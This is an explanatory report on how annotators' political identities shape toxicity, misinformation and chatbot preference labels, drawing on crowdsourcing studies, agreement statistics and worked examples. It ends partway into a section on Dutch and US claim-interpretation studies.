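# How annotators' political identities affect AI safety and misinformation labels

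## How people's ratings become labels, and who the raters are

Content filters, misinformation detectors and chatbots learn much of their behaviour from human judgments. Companies and researchers pay people, called annotators or raters, to read and judge posts, news claims or chatbot answers, and engineers then train a model to reproduce those judgments. In some projects, a language model does part of the rating. A toxicity label records the judgment that a text is offensive, hateful or otherwise harmful to its readers or targets. A misinformation label records the judgment that a claim, article or source is false or misleading.

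Researchers usually measure annotators' political identity by asking for their party or their position on a scale from liberal to conservative. A workforce that leans one way will skew a model only if people with different politics also rate the same material differently, so researchers need to measure both the workforce's politics and the differences in ratings. Most of the data come from the United States, where two large parties make the groups easy to define, and the findings may not hold elsewhere.

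### From a post to a toxicity label

A team might ask raters to label an angry comment under a news video about a gun law. The raters' political identities can affect the label at four points: when the team recruits them, when they interpret the instructions, when they judge the comment, and when the team combines their answers.

Researchers usually recruit raters online. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), a dataset of toxicity ratings, they hired 828 people in the US through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid study participants. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid workers ten cents for each YouTube comment they judged. The pool is everyone who could take such a job, and a comment's panel is the few people who rate it. Panels tend to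 be small. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses two well-known datasets that, after cleaning, have about four raters per text for hate speech and about six for toxicity. Weerasooriya and colleagues aimed for an unusually large panel of twenty per comment.

Next, the raters read a question. In *ModelCitizens*, they scored each post from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic). In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked raters how offensive and how racist a post seemed to them. The researchers chose not to impose a definition because earlier work had found large disagreement even when raters had one. An open question leaves raters to decide what "offensive" covers. Someone who takes it to mean swearing and someone who takes it to mean contempt for a group will score the gun comment differently because they are answering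 different questions. Two people who read the question the same way can still disagree about whether mocking gun owners is an insult or fair argument.

The team then combines the ratings into one label, a step called aggregation. Different aggregation rules can produce different labels. Suppose five raters score the comment 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5. The average is 3.2, so a team that treats anything above 3 as toxic will label the comment toxic. A team that takes a majority vote will label it harmless, because three of the five raters gave it a low score. If the two high scores came from the only Republicans on the panel, the vote removes their view from the data, while the average keeps some of it. Sap and colleagues point out that most earlier work on toxic language assumed each post had one correct label and got it by averaging the scores of a small set of raters.

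Finally, developers use the label to train a classifier, a model that assigns the same kinds of label to new texts. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels on thousands of examples. The training file normally holds only the comment and its final label, so it doesn't record the two raters' dissent. Reusing old data can simplify the labels further. To train eight classifiers on published datasets, Weerasooriya and colleagues reduced each dataset's own categories to "offensive" and "not offensive".

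To find out how far raters agree in the first place, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rate. Suppose two raters each flag 20 of 100 comments and agree on 80 of the 100. By chance, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of the comments, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance; Weerasooriya and colleagues describe values between 0.41 and 0.60 as moderate. The same formula can compare two parties instead of two people if the researcher first takes each party's majority label for every comment.

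### From a pair of answers to a reward model

Chatbot training uses comparisons between answers. Suppose a user asks whether voter ID laws are racist, and the model writes two answers. One sets out the arguments on each side. The other concludes that the laws burden Black voters more and explains why. An annotator reads both and records which they think is better, and that choice is a preference label.

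*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages. Engineers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then use the preference labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to write answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version. The reward model also scores answers that no person has read, so a political tilt in the labels can spread to topics and phrasings that the annotators never saw.

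Aggregation is harder to see here than in the toxicity case. Even if nobody counts votes on the voter ID pair, the reward model has to fit one set of scores to everybody's choices, so where raters disagree, the scores blend their preferences. The standard theory assumes that each pair has one stable probability of raters preferring one answer to the other, and that disagreement is noise that should average out with enough labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk object that averaging removes only errors that point in different directions, so a persistent shift in one direction remains however large the dataset. They are concerned with annotators who work under stress, and they offer a hypothesis about that but no experimental result. The statistical point also applies to politics. If two thirds of the raters prefer a certain kind of answer for political reasons, collecting ten times as many labels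 from the same pool only gives a more precise estimate of what that pool prefers.

### Instructions and disclosure at AI companies

Commercial annotators often work from a detailed manual, which can itself have political content. In *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, republished by CBS News in 2025, Snoswell describes how developers write down their preferred ethical stances and how human reviewers or AI systems then use the document as a marking scheme. Citing a Business Insider investigation, Snoswell gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok and told its human "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". xAI also wrote in its onboarding documents that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", but should avoid answers that credit both sides of a debate when only one has merit.

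That last rule requires tutors to make a political judgment. Under the manual, tutors should mark down the even-handed answer in the voter ID example if they think one side has no case, and reward it if they think both sides have one. So even when a company's rules are explicit, the labels can depend on who applies them.

xAI is not necessarily the only company with political content in its instructions. Snoswell thinks Musk's public statements make xAI's values easy to trace, while outsiders have to guess why a competitor's system misfires. Futurism reports that the magazine Inc. uncovered another set of guidelines, the safety guidelines of Surge AI, a large data-labelling company. That version, last updated in July 2024, covers hate speech and violence, among other topics.

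It is even harder for outsiders to learn the politics of the people who apply such guidelines. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference datasets open to researchers typically contain the prompt, the two answers, the choice and often a timestamp, but do not reliably identify the rater. Without an identifier, researchers can't tell whether ten labels came from ten people or one, let alone match them to a party. US party affiliation might also be the wrong measure. Futurism describes a contract workforce that often lives in countries such as the Philippines, Pakistan, Kenya and India, where "Democrat" and "Republican" are of little use for describing a person's politics.

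Academic datasets are more open, but unevenly. *Who and What?* (2026) analyses four of them and lists a political variable for two; a third has the raters' moral values and country instead. *ToxiREX* (2026), a multilingual toxicity dataset, includes a column for political leaning. Its Spanish, German and Turkish annotators were nine students, seven of them on bachelor's courses in artificial intelligence, and one of the Turkish students is listed as "Non-political". For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six people living in Germany judged whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. The researchers list not screening them for political orientation as a limitation, since raters' politics may well affect how they read such comments. With so few raters, one or two people can determine which way the whole dataset leans.

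### Which way the pools lean

Because of gaps like these, most of what is known about annotators' politics comes from the online platforms that academics use. Weerasooriya and colleagues first ran a pilot on Mechanical Turk, with 270 comments and no political restrictions. Of the 117 people who took part, 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents. For the main study, they reserved places for each group. Sap and colleagues ran a screening survey on Mechanical Turk to get a politically varied group, but their 641 participants were still 59% liberal and 29% conservative. The 173 participants in their smaller study were 54% liberal and 30% conservative.

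The lean also appears on recruitment services other than Mechanical Turk. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, surveyed 1,758 Americans across six recruitment services and compared them with the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey weighted to match the population. Participants on Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch's quality-filtered version of it, and Prolific were more liberal and more Democratic than the benchmark. Three market-research panels also had more Democrats than the benchmark, though the difference was marginal on one of them, and they did not differ reliably from it in ideology.

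These results probably understate the liberal lean of an ordinary annotation job. Cohen and colleagues recruited adults of all ages and made their comparisons at age 48, whereas a job open to anyone on a crowdsourcing site gets mostly young adults. In the study's data, each additional year of age was associated with a shift of about 0.03 points toward the conservative end of a seven-point scale, or more than a full point over forty years. The answers date from spring and early summer 2021, so they are better evidence of the lean's direction than of its size. Recent research on Prolific also indicates a direction, but it doesn't seem to give party percentages for an unrestricted pool in 2025 or 2026.

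Paying for a better sample may not make it politically balanced. Prolific sells a "representative sample", but the standard US version balances only age, sex and ethnicity. Customers who want political balance have to choose a separate option, which sorts Americans into Republicans, Democrats and Independents. Even then, there may be too few suitable people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports trouble finding a politically balanced group on Mechanical Turk that also met quality requirements, and similar trouble at the more expensive polling firm YouGov, although the study's tasks were unusually long.

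Platforms with more careful raters may also have less representative ones. Cohen and colleagues cite *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples*, in which Prolific and CloudResearch gave better data but matched the population less well than the panel company Lucid. According to an outside summary of that study, all nine samples were further from the population benchmark for Republicans than for others. If the summary is right, adding more Republicans from the same platforms would correct their share of the sample, but they would still be somewhat unrepresentative of Republicans in general. *Informational ecosystems partially explain differences in socioenvironmental conceptual associations* is more reassuring. Its CloudResearch sample leaned left, but it cites earlier evidence that liberals and conservatives on such platforms have similar values and personality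 traits to their counterparts in the general population.

Self-reported politics can also be false. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) draws on a survey carried out just after the 2024 US election, in which bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump. Their answers had offset part of the sample's Democratic lean, so all three remedies that Pew tested made the overestimate of Democratic support modestly worse. Pew studied polls and votes, and annotation platforms may screen their members better, but the result is a reason not to take every "Republican" in a cheap online pool at face value.

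A team that chooses raters by identity can shift the politics of its pool without meaning to. Among the raters in *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of how people judge harm from AI, conservatives placed more importance on religion (an absolute correlation of 0.45), while women and people who are not heterosexual were somewhat more liberal. *ModelCitizens* concentrated on eight identity groups that often face abuse online. There are good reasons to ask those groups about abuse, but selecting for them is likely to change the political mix.

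### From pool to panel

How much a lean in the pool matters for one comment depends on who lands on its panel. If each place goes to a random member of a large pool with the pilot's shares, the chances follow from the binomial formula. The probability that a panel of five contains no Republican is 0.77⁵, or about 27%. For a Democratic majority, one adds up the chances of three, four and five Democrats:

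10 × 0.66³ × 0.34² + 5 × 0.66⁴ × 0.34 + 0.66⁵ ≈ 0.78

The same sums for other panel sizes give the following.

| Panel size | Democratic majority | Republican majority | No Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 13% | 46% |
| 5 | 78% | 8% | 27% |
| 9 | 84% | 3% | 10% |

Larger panels are less likely to leave out a party, but they are more likely to have a Democratic majority because the pool they are drawn from leans Democratic. Hiring more people from the same pool therefore doesn't correct the lean.

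Political groups are likely to be spread less evenly across real panels than across random draws. Prolific fills places mainly first come, first served, so the time a job is posted can affect who takes it. Workers also tend to rate in batches. Weerasooriya and colleagues released their comments thirty at a time. If a job like that were open to anyone, a panel that happened to include no Republicans would rate all thirty comments in a batch.

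The political makeup of the rater pool affects labels only when the groups rate a comment differently. If 80% of Democrats, Republicans and Independents alike would flag a comment, a majority of a five-person panel will flag it about 94% of the time, whatever the panel's politics. But if 70% of Democrats, 50% of Independents and 30% of Republicans would flag it, a five-person panel drawn from the pilot's pool will label it offensive about 66% of the time. That figure would be 50% if the two parties had equal shares of the pool, and 34% if their shares were swapped. Over thousands of such comments, the random variation between panels averages out, but the difference between the pilot pool's 66% and the balanced pool's 50% remains in the training data.

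Comments that divide raters do seem to be common in political discussion. In Weerasooriya and colleagues' ratings, even the two groups that agreed most, Democrats and Independents, reached a kappa of only 0.43. However, the researchers had deliberately included many comments on which classifiers disagreed, and some of the disagreement among raters is ordinary variation between individuals.

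## How political identity relates to ratings of toxic speech

Researchers can separate political disagreement from ordinary variation between people by asking a large, politically mixed group to rate the same posts. Sap and colleagues did this in March and April 2021 with 641 American participants. Each participant rated 15 short posts, chosen so that each had only one of three features. Five posts were anti-Black. Five were in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The other five contained swearing but no slurs, such as a complaint about mosquito bites.

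After rating each post for offensiveness and racism, participants answered questions about their politics and seven sets of attitudes. The researchers measured one set, which they call racist beliefs, with an established questionnaire, the Modern Racism Scale. People score high on it if they agree, for example, that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the US.

### Racism, dialect and swearing

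Conservatives gave the anti-Black posts lower racism ratings than liberals did, with a correlation of −0.44 between conservatism and the ratings (0 means no linear relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one). Racist beliefs were more strongly correlated with lower ratings (−0.57). Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings associated with the trait, which is about 19% for conservatism and 33% for racist beliefs. People who thought offensive speech should be unrestricted also gave lower racism ratings (−0.47), while people who thought hate speech harms its targets gave higher ones (0.53).

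The anti-Black posts still scored high overall, with average offensiveness ratings of 3.59 out of 5 from White participants and 3.85 from Black participants. Much of the political difference is therefore probably in how offensive participants found the posts, rather than whether they found them offensive. A team that records only "toxic" or "not toxic" would lose some of that difference.

By contrast, conservatives found the posts with swearing somewhat more offensive (a correlation of 0.17), and so did people who valued tradition, obedience and respect for elders (0.25). Conservatives also tended to rate the AAE posts as more racist, but that correlation was tiny (0.08) and just missed statistical significance.

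Conservatism and racist beliefs overlapped heavily in this sample, with a correlation of 0.70. The published figures allow a rough check on which of the two was doing the work. A partial correlation estimates how far conservatism and racism ratings go together among people with the same racist-beliefs score:

(−0.441 − 0.703 × (−0.574)) / √((1 − 0.703²)(1 − 0.574²)) ≈ −0.06

Holding racist beliefs fixed therefore removes almost all of the relationship between conservatism and the ratings. Holding conservatism fixed instead leaves a correlation of about −0.41 between racist beliefs and the ratings. On these figures, a conservative who scored low on the racist beliefs scale would rate the anti-Black posts much as a low-scoring liberal would. However, the scale includes political opinions, such as the view that government and the news media show minorities more respect than they deserve, so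 the calculation can't cleanly separate prejudice from politics. If people take some of these beliefs from their party, holding the beliefs fixed also removes part of the party's influence.

Sap and colleagues then ran a second study that looked more like a real annotation job. In it, 173 participants rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Each post received six ratings, two from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black participants. Posts could now combine features, so an anti-Black or AAE post might also contain swearing. To keep the job short, the researchers asked only one question per attitude.

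| Posts and type of rating | Conservatism, 15 posts | Racist beliefs, 15 posts | Conservatism, 571 posts | Racist beliefs, 571 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black, racist | −0.44 | −0.57 | none | −0.19 |
| Anti-Black, offensive | −0.37 | −0.51 | none | −0.13 |
| AAE, racist | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.09 | 0.21 | none |
| AAE, offensive | none | none | 0.14 | 0.13 (borderline) |
| Swearing, racist | none | none | 0.20 | none |
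| Swearing, offensive | 0.17 | none | 0.13 (borderline) | none |

In the table, "none" means no statistically significant association. The first study's figures are correlations and the second study's are regression coefficients, so their signs are comparable but not their sizes.

Both studies linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but only the first found a link with conservatism. The second study is only weak evidence against a political difference, because it had far fewer participants and its 113 anti-Black posts received fewer than 700 ratings, about four per participant. But without a replication, the correlation of −0.44 rests on five posts, some of which resemble political complaints. One reads, "Where is white history month?" A conservative might see that as an argument about fairness, but would be less likely to see an open insult that way.

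The result for African American English (AAE) became firmer, with conservatives rating these posts as both more offensive and more racist. The gap was widest for posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed (a coefficient of 0.47 for racism ratings). Sap and colleagues suggest that some raters treat any mention of race as racist. Raters may also disagree about whether a slur is racist no matter who uses it, and those who take the speaker's identity into account often won't mark these posts as racist.

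### Agreement between the parties

Whereas Sap and colleagues chose posts to isolate particular features, Weerasooriya and colleagues used ordinary political argument from YouTube comments on CNN, Fox News and MSNBC videos. Their final dataset had 1,110 general comments, 600 containing the word "abortion" and 600 containing "gun". At least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents rated each comment. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between the groups' majority verdicts.

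| Groups compared | General comments | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and Independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

On comments about abortion, Democrats disagreed with both other groups, but those two groups still agreed with each other about as much as they did on general comments. On comments about guns, no two groups agreed.

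A kappa near zero means that the two parties agree about as often as they would by chance. If they flagged opposite comments, kappa would be clearly negative. Kappa can also be low when nearly every comment gets the same label. If two groups each flag 90 of 100 comments, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance alone, so agreeing on exactly 82 gives a kappa of 0. Each group's verdict may also depend on only six people, so two panels of six Democrats would often disagree too. The guns result calls for particular caution because, if a left–right split were the whole explanation, we would expect Independents to agree at least a little with one side.

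Some of the differences in the YouTube ratings match Sap and colleagues' findings. Among general comments containing a common swear word, Republicans marked 94% as offensive and Democrats 88%. Democrats, but not Republicans, took offence at some comments without swearing, such as one that played down deaths from Covid and one that complained of "White shaming".

### Guessing what offends the other side

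A team that can't recruit enough Republicans might ask its Democrats what Republicans would find offensive. Weerasooriya and colleagues tested how well this works by having every rater also guess how the two groups they did not belong to would react. The researchers call the guessed reaction vicarious offence.

On general comments, the guesses matched the other groups' verdicts about as closely as the groups' own verdicts matched each other. Guesses about Democrats agreed with Democrats' own verdicts at a kappa of 0.46 when they came from Independents and 0.38 when they came from Republicans. Guesses about Republicans were slightly worse, at 0.37 from Democrats and 0.35 from Independents. Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans were the worst at guessing other groups' verdicts and that their own verdicts were the hardest to guess.

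The ranking depends on the measure, though. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) analysed the same dataset with other statistics and judged Democrats to be the worst at guessing. On one measure that compares majority verdicts, Democrats scored 0.25 when guessing about Republicans, Independents scored 0.35 when guessing about Republicans, and Republicans scored 0.33 when guessing about Democrats. The differences are small and the conclusions change between analyses, so these results don't reliably show which party understands the other less.

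On the abortion comments, Independents and Republicans largely agreed with each other about what would offend Democrats (a kappa of 0.57), but their guesses matched Democrats' actual judgments no better than chance (0.00 and −0.05). They seem to have shared a mistaken picture of Democrats. A team with no Democrats on its panel could easily mistake this agreement for accuracy.

### Offensive does not mean removable

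Raters who call a comment offensive often don't want it taken down. Weerasooriya and colleagues asked raters whether each comment should be allowed on social media. Democrats and Republicans each wanted to remove 23% of the general comments that their own group had marked as offensive, and Independents wanted to remove 17%. For comments about guns, the figures were 26% for Republicans, 23% for Democrats and 14% for Independents. For comments about abortion, they were 23% for Democrats and 21% for both Republicans and Independents.

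The parties were therefore much closer on how much to remove than on which comments were offensive. Each group was choosing from its own list, so equal percentages don't show that they would remove the same comments. But the results suggest that people can disagree politically over a toxicity label without disagreeing over moderation policy. A label's consequences depend on how a platform uses it. A platform that deletes everything its raters find offensive will remove about four times as much as either party's raters asked for.

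### When right-leaning raters apply the label more

In a study of abuse aimed at women, conservatives had a lower threshold for hate speech, the reverse of the pattern for the anti-Black posts. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, recruited 109 US workers on Mechanical Turk to label tweets directed at seven public figures. Each worker first sorted 15 tweets into "hate speech" and "not hate speech", then labelled 15 others as either "not hate speech" or one of five kinds of hate speech, such as threats or sexualised abuse.

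In the first task, right-leaning workers labelled 41.5% of tweets as hate speech and left-leaning workers 28.9%. In the second, the figures rose to 68.1% and 45.4%. The researchers' own expert labels, overseen by a specialist in anti-discrimination law, classed 36% of the 140 tweets as hate speech. Left-leaning workers agreed with the experts more often, on 70% of tweets in the first task compared with 63% for right-leaning workers. Both groups' overall rates in that task were about equally far from 36%, so flagging too many tweets doesn't fully explain the right-leaning workers' lower agreement; they also flagged different tweets. Agreement with the experts doesn't prove that a label is right, because the experts had to make the same contestable judgments.

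Attitudes to women may partly explain the political gap, if right-leaning workers were more likely to believe that women need protecting. Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, which includes this belief, applied the hate label more often (a rank correlation of 0.48 across both tasks). Hostile sexism had little relationship with how often workers used the label (0.13).

Another possible explanation is careless answering. In the second task, five of the six options counted as hate speech, so a worker who clicked at random would apply the label 83% of the time. Hettiachchi and colleagues excluded nine people who failed attention checks, but some careless workers may have remained. The sample also had more right-leaning workers (47) than left-leaning ones (39), which is unusual for a platform whose workers lean left. The researchers note that self-reported traits are hard to verify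 on crowdsourcing platforms, so some workers may have misreported their politics. The study is also small, so I would put little weight on the exact percentages.

It is useful for the direction of the difference, which fits the other evidence that conservatives object more readily to crude or disrespectful language.

Across these studies, the relationship between raters' politics and their ratings varied with the type of speech. Conservatives gave higher toxicity ratings to swearing, African American English (AAE) and abuse of women, and lower ratings to some anti-Black posts. All the participants lived in the US, and some of the pattern is tied to American conditions, such as the history of AAE there and of the argument over who may use which slur. Raters in other countries may divide differently.

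### Why overall rates can hide the difference

The largest survey of this kind found almost no overall gap between liberals and conservatives. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, recruited 17,280 Americans on Mechanical Turk. Each participant rated 20 comments from a collection of 107,620 taken from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous message board 4chan. The researchers deliberately included many comments like those that had divided raters in a pilot. They counted any rating of "moderately toxic" or higher as toxic, then estimated how the odds of a toxic rating varied with each participant trait, holding the other traits constant.

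Kumar and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between liberal participants and otherwise similar conservatives in their odds of calling a comment toxic. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The conservatives' estimated odds were 1.02 times the liberals'. If a liberal called 30% of comments toxic, which is odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43, a similar conservative would call about 30.5% toxic. Independents had slightly lower odds than liberals (0.90 times), so a similar independent would call about 28% toxic.

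Other traits mattered much more than political identity. Participants who said religion was very important to them had 1.84 times the odds of rating a comment toxic compared with those who said it was not important, which would raise a 30% chance to 44%. The odds ratio was 1.64 for LGBTQ+ participants, which would raise the same 30% to 41%, and 1.48 for people who had been targets of toxic content online, which would raise it to 39%.

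Kumar and colleagues held religion constant, so the ratio of 1.02 for political identity compares conservatives with equally religious liberals. But religious people are more common among American conservatives. A team that recruits more conservatives will usually recruit more religious raters too, and may get more comments rated toxic than the ratio implies. The model also held constant participants' opinions about toxic content as a problem and who should deal with it, which may themselves be partly political.

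Opposite differences can also cancel each other out. The following figures are invented, but their directions match Sap and colleagues' first study.

| Kind of comment | Number | Liberals flag | Conservatives flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a racial minority | 30 | 80% (24 comments) | 60% (18 comments) |
| Swearing without an attack | 40 | 20% (8 comments) | 35% (14 comments) |
| Neither | 30 | 10% (3 comments) | 10% (3 comments) |
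| All comments | 100 | 35% | 35% |

Conservatives and liberals have exactly the same odds of flagging a comment drawn at random from this collection. Conservatives' odds of flagging a comment are 0.38 times liberals' odds for racial attacks and 2.15 times liberals' odds for swearing. A classifier trained on conservatives' labels would flag as many comments as one trained on liberals' labels, but it would miss more racial attacks and flag more swearing.

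In Kumar and colleagues' collection, participants cited profanity as a reason for 52% of the comments they considered toxic, and an attack on someone's identity for 51%. The researchers also suggest that the political differences they found may reflect the particular discussions in their data. It is therefore plausible that the overall gap is small because opposite political gaps on the two kinds of content cancelled out, but the odds ratio isn't enough to confirm it. Politics may also have little influence on how people rate most comments. Researchers would need to estimate the political gap separately for each kind of content to tell which explanation is right.

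### How much a rater's party says about the rater

Even where the parties differ on average, their members vary a lot. In Kumar and colleagues' data, all five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of comments. Some of the variation arises because the same person can rate differently on different days. One worker interviewed by Hettiachchi and colleagues said that a bad mood about "how sensitive the whole world is today" could lead to a "non-hate" label.

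In the first study by Sap and colleagues, the correlation between conservatism and racism ratings of anti-Black posts was −0.44. If both followed a bell curve, the more conservative of two randomly chosen participants would give the posts the lower rating about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For swearing, where the correlation was 0.17, the more conservative participant would give the higher rating about 55% of the time. These figures use each person's average rating over five posts, so predictions of a single rating would be less accurate.

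Pandita and colleagues tested whether members of a party agree with each other more than they agree with everyone else. They used Krippendorff's alpha and a related statistic, which correct for chance as kappa does but work with any number of raters. On the YouTube comments, Democrats' agreement was 0.18 among themselves and 0.15 with others. Republicans scored 0.14 and 0.15, so they agreed with outsiders about as well as with each other. Independents had the highest figures, 0.21 and 0.18. All of these values are low and the gaps within each pair are small, so most of the disagreement was between individuals, including those in the same party.

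The finer comparisons in that study depend on which raters are included. In a sample of 5,000 of Kumar and colleagues' comments, Republicans again agreed least with each other, at 0.19. But when the researchers removed 17 raters with low quality scores, 12 of them Republicans, the Republican figure rose to 0.31, the highest of the three groups. Some increase was inevitable because raters who agree more with others get higher quality scores, but the figures for Democrats and Independents barely changed. On the YouTube comments, Democratic women had very low agreement with everyone else on majority verdicts, at 0.09, but the same kind of filtering raised that to 0.21. Pandita and colleagues caution against treating their p-values as a strict test of significance.

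The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a group's average describes each of its members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing raters' group membership helps a model predict each person's ratings. They trained a model on about 112,000 ratings by 5,002 of Kumar and colleagues' participants, with a separate output layer for each person. They then added layers shared by everyone in the same group, such as all women or everyone aged 25 to 34. As a control, they trained another version after randomly shuffling people between groups.

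Once the model had learned from a person's own ratings, adding layers for real groups, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, did not significantly improve its score. For women, it scored 62.2 out of 100 without group layers, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the random ones, on a measure that gives equal weight to toxic and harmless verdicts.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographic details help predict a person's ratings, including when nothing else is known about that person. They trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, to predict individual ratings from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education. The five datasets covered offensiveness, politeness, the safety of chatbot conversations and two other subjective judgments. The demographic details helped the model predict how raters from its training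 data would rate new texts, but an arbitrary ID number for each rater helped much more. For raters the model had never seen, the details gave a negligible gain over the text alone. The improvement for familiar raters came mainly from people with a unique combination of traits, which suggests that the model was using the combination to recognise individuals.

Both experiments give good reason not to guess one person's ratings from a demographic profile, but neither included political identity. Political identity may predict ratings better than the traits they tested, at least for some content. In Sap and colleagues' first study, the gap between men and women in racism ratings of anti-Black posts was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17, well below the 0.44 for conservatism. Orlikowski and colleagues also used a broad collection of toxic comments, and they expect group information to help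 more when the content concerns the groups themselves. The 2025 paper makes a similar point about LGBTQ raters and homophobic posts. By that reasoning, party should be most useful for comments about politics, which neither experiment tested separately.

A more basic limit to the objection is that politics can affect aggregated labels even when it predicts individual ratings poorly. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans would flag a certain comment. Guessing a rater's answer from their party would be right only 55% of the time. But a majority of a five-person panel would flag the comment 59% of the time if all five were Democrats and 41% of the time if all were Republicans. With panels of 101 people, where individual differences largely cancel out, the figures would be about 84% and 16%.

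## How political identity relates to judgments of what is false

Raters' disagreements about whether a claim is true, unlike those about whether a post is offensive, can often be settled by checking records, statistics or the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. Researchers can therefore measure how well a political group tells true claims from false ones and, separately, how much it favours claims that suit its own side.

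### Discernment and partisan bias

Discernment is how much higher a group rates true items than false ones. Partisan bias is how much higher it rates items that suit its side (congenial items) than items that suit the other side (uncongenial items). Suppose a group of Democrats rates equal numbers of each kind of headline from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The average ratings in this example are invented.

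| Headlines | Congenial | Uncongenial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.725 |
| False | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.45 | |

Discernment is 0.725 − 0.325 = 0.40, and partisan bias is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. If a team labels anything rated below 0.5 as misinformation, a typical headline of each kind gets the right label despite the Democrats' bias.

The bias would change the label of a headline closer to the cutoff. If it raises and lowers ratings equally, a misleading headline that the Democratic annotators would rate at 0.45 if it helped neither party would get 0.525 if it helped Democrats and 0.375 if it helped Republicans. It would therefore pass as true only if it helped their party. Real headlines also vary around the average for their kind. If the ratings of each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, the team would wrongly label about 16%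 of uncongenial true headlines as misinformation, compared with 2% of congenial ones. It would also miss 25% of congenial false headlines and 5% of uncongenial ones.

Neither discernment nor bias measures a general tendency to believe headlines. Adding 0.15 to all four averages in the table changes neither measure, but it raises the typical congenial false headline to 0.55, above the cut-off, so annotators would mislabel it. The typical uncongenial false headline rises only to 0.40, and they would still label it correctly. A trusting group with a modest bias can therefore make most of its mistakes in its own side's favour.

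### Rating politicians' statements

Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, found that American workers on Mechanical Turk were too trusting. They used existing ratings of 180 political statements, 120 of them from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, and 60 from the fact-checkers at the Australian broadcaster ABC. The set had equal numbers from each country's two main parties at every level of truthfulness. They converted all the ratings to a scale of −1 (false), 0 (in between) and 1 (true), then subtracted the experts' rating from each worker's.

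The 200 workers in this first dataset rated statements 0.32 too high on average. Republicans and very conservative workers tended to be more generous than others. Workers, mainly Republicans, also had a slight tendency to overrate statements from their own side. Because workers were too generous to both sides, the average worker judged the other party's statements more accurately than their own party's.

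Draws and colleagues then tested these patterns as hypotheses, using new ratings from 302 people. They registered their predictions and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to mistake a chance pattern for a finding. Workers were again too generous, by 0.33, but showed no significant sign of favouring statements from their own party (F = 1.59, p = 0.112). Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly in overall generosity (p = 0.232).

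Workers tended to overrate the truthfulness of statements by speakers they liked and underrate it for speakers they disliked. The correlation between liking a speaker and the error in the rating was 0.25, so liking accounts for about 6% of the variation in errors. Some of this effect could be partisan bias, since people tend to like politicians from their own party. Some workers may also have come to like a speaker because they believed the statement.

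The study is weak evidence that partisan bias is absent, and Draws and colleagues say they can draw no conclusion about it. Only 27% of the workers, or about 80 people, were Republicans, and each worker rated just three statements from each American party. The statistical test also included the two Australian parties, which few American workers would see as their own side or the opposing one.

Although 53% of the workers called themselves Democrats, 53% of all workers agreed with building a wall on the US southern border. Some may have agreed with whatever they read. Because workers rated truthfulness on a scale from "strong disagreement" to "strong agreement", this habit would also make them look too trusting and blur any difference between the parties.

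### Working out what a sentence claims

Before judging whether a claim is true, a rater has to decide what it asserts. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, tested whether politics affects that step. They recruited 2,000 people in the Netherlands in May 2022 and 2,000 in the US in January 2023, though they preregistered only the Dutch study. Participants read sentences about a party and said whether the party was for something, against it or taking no stance.

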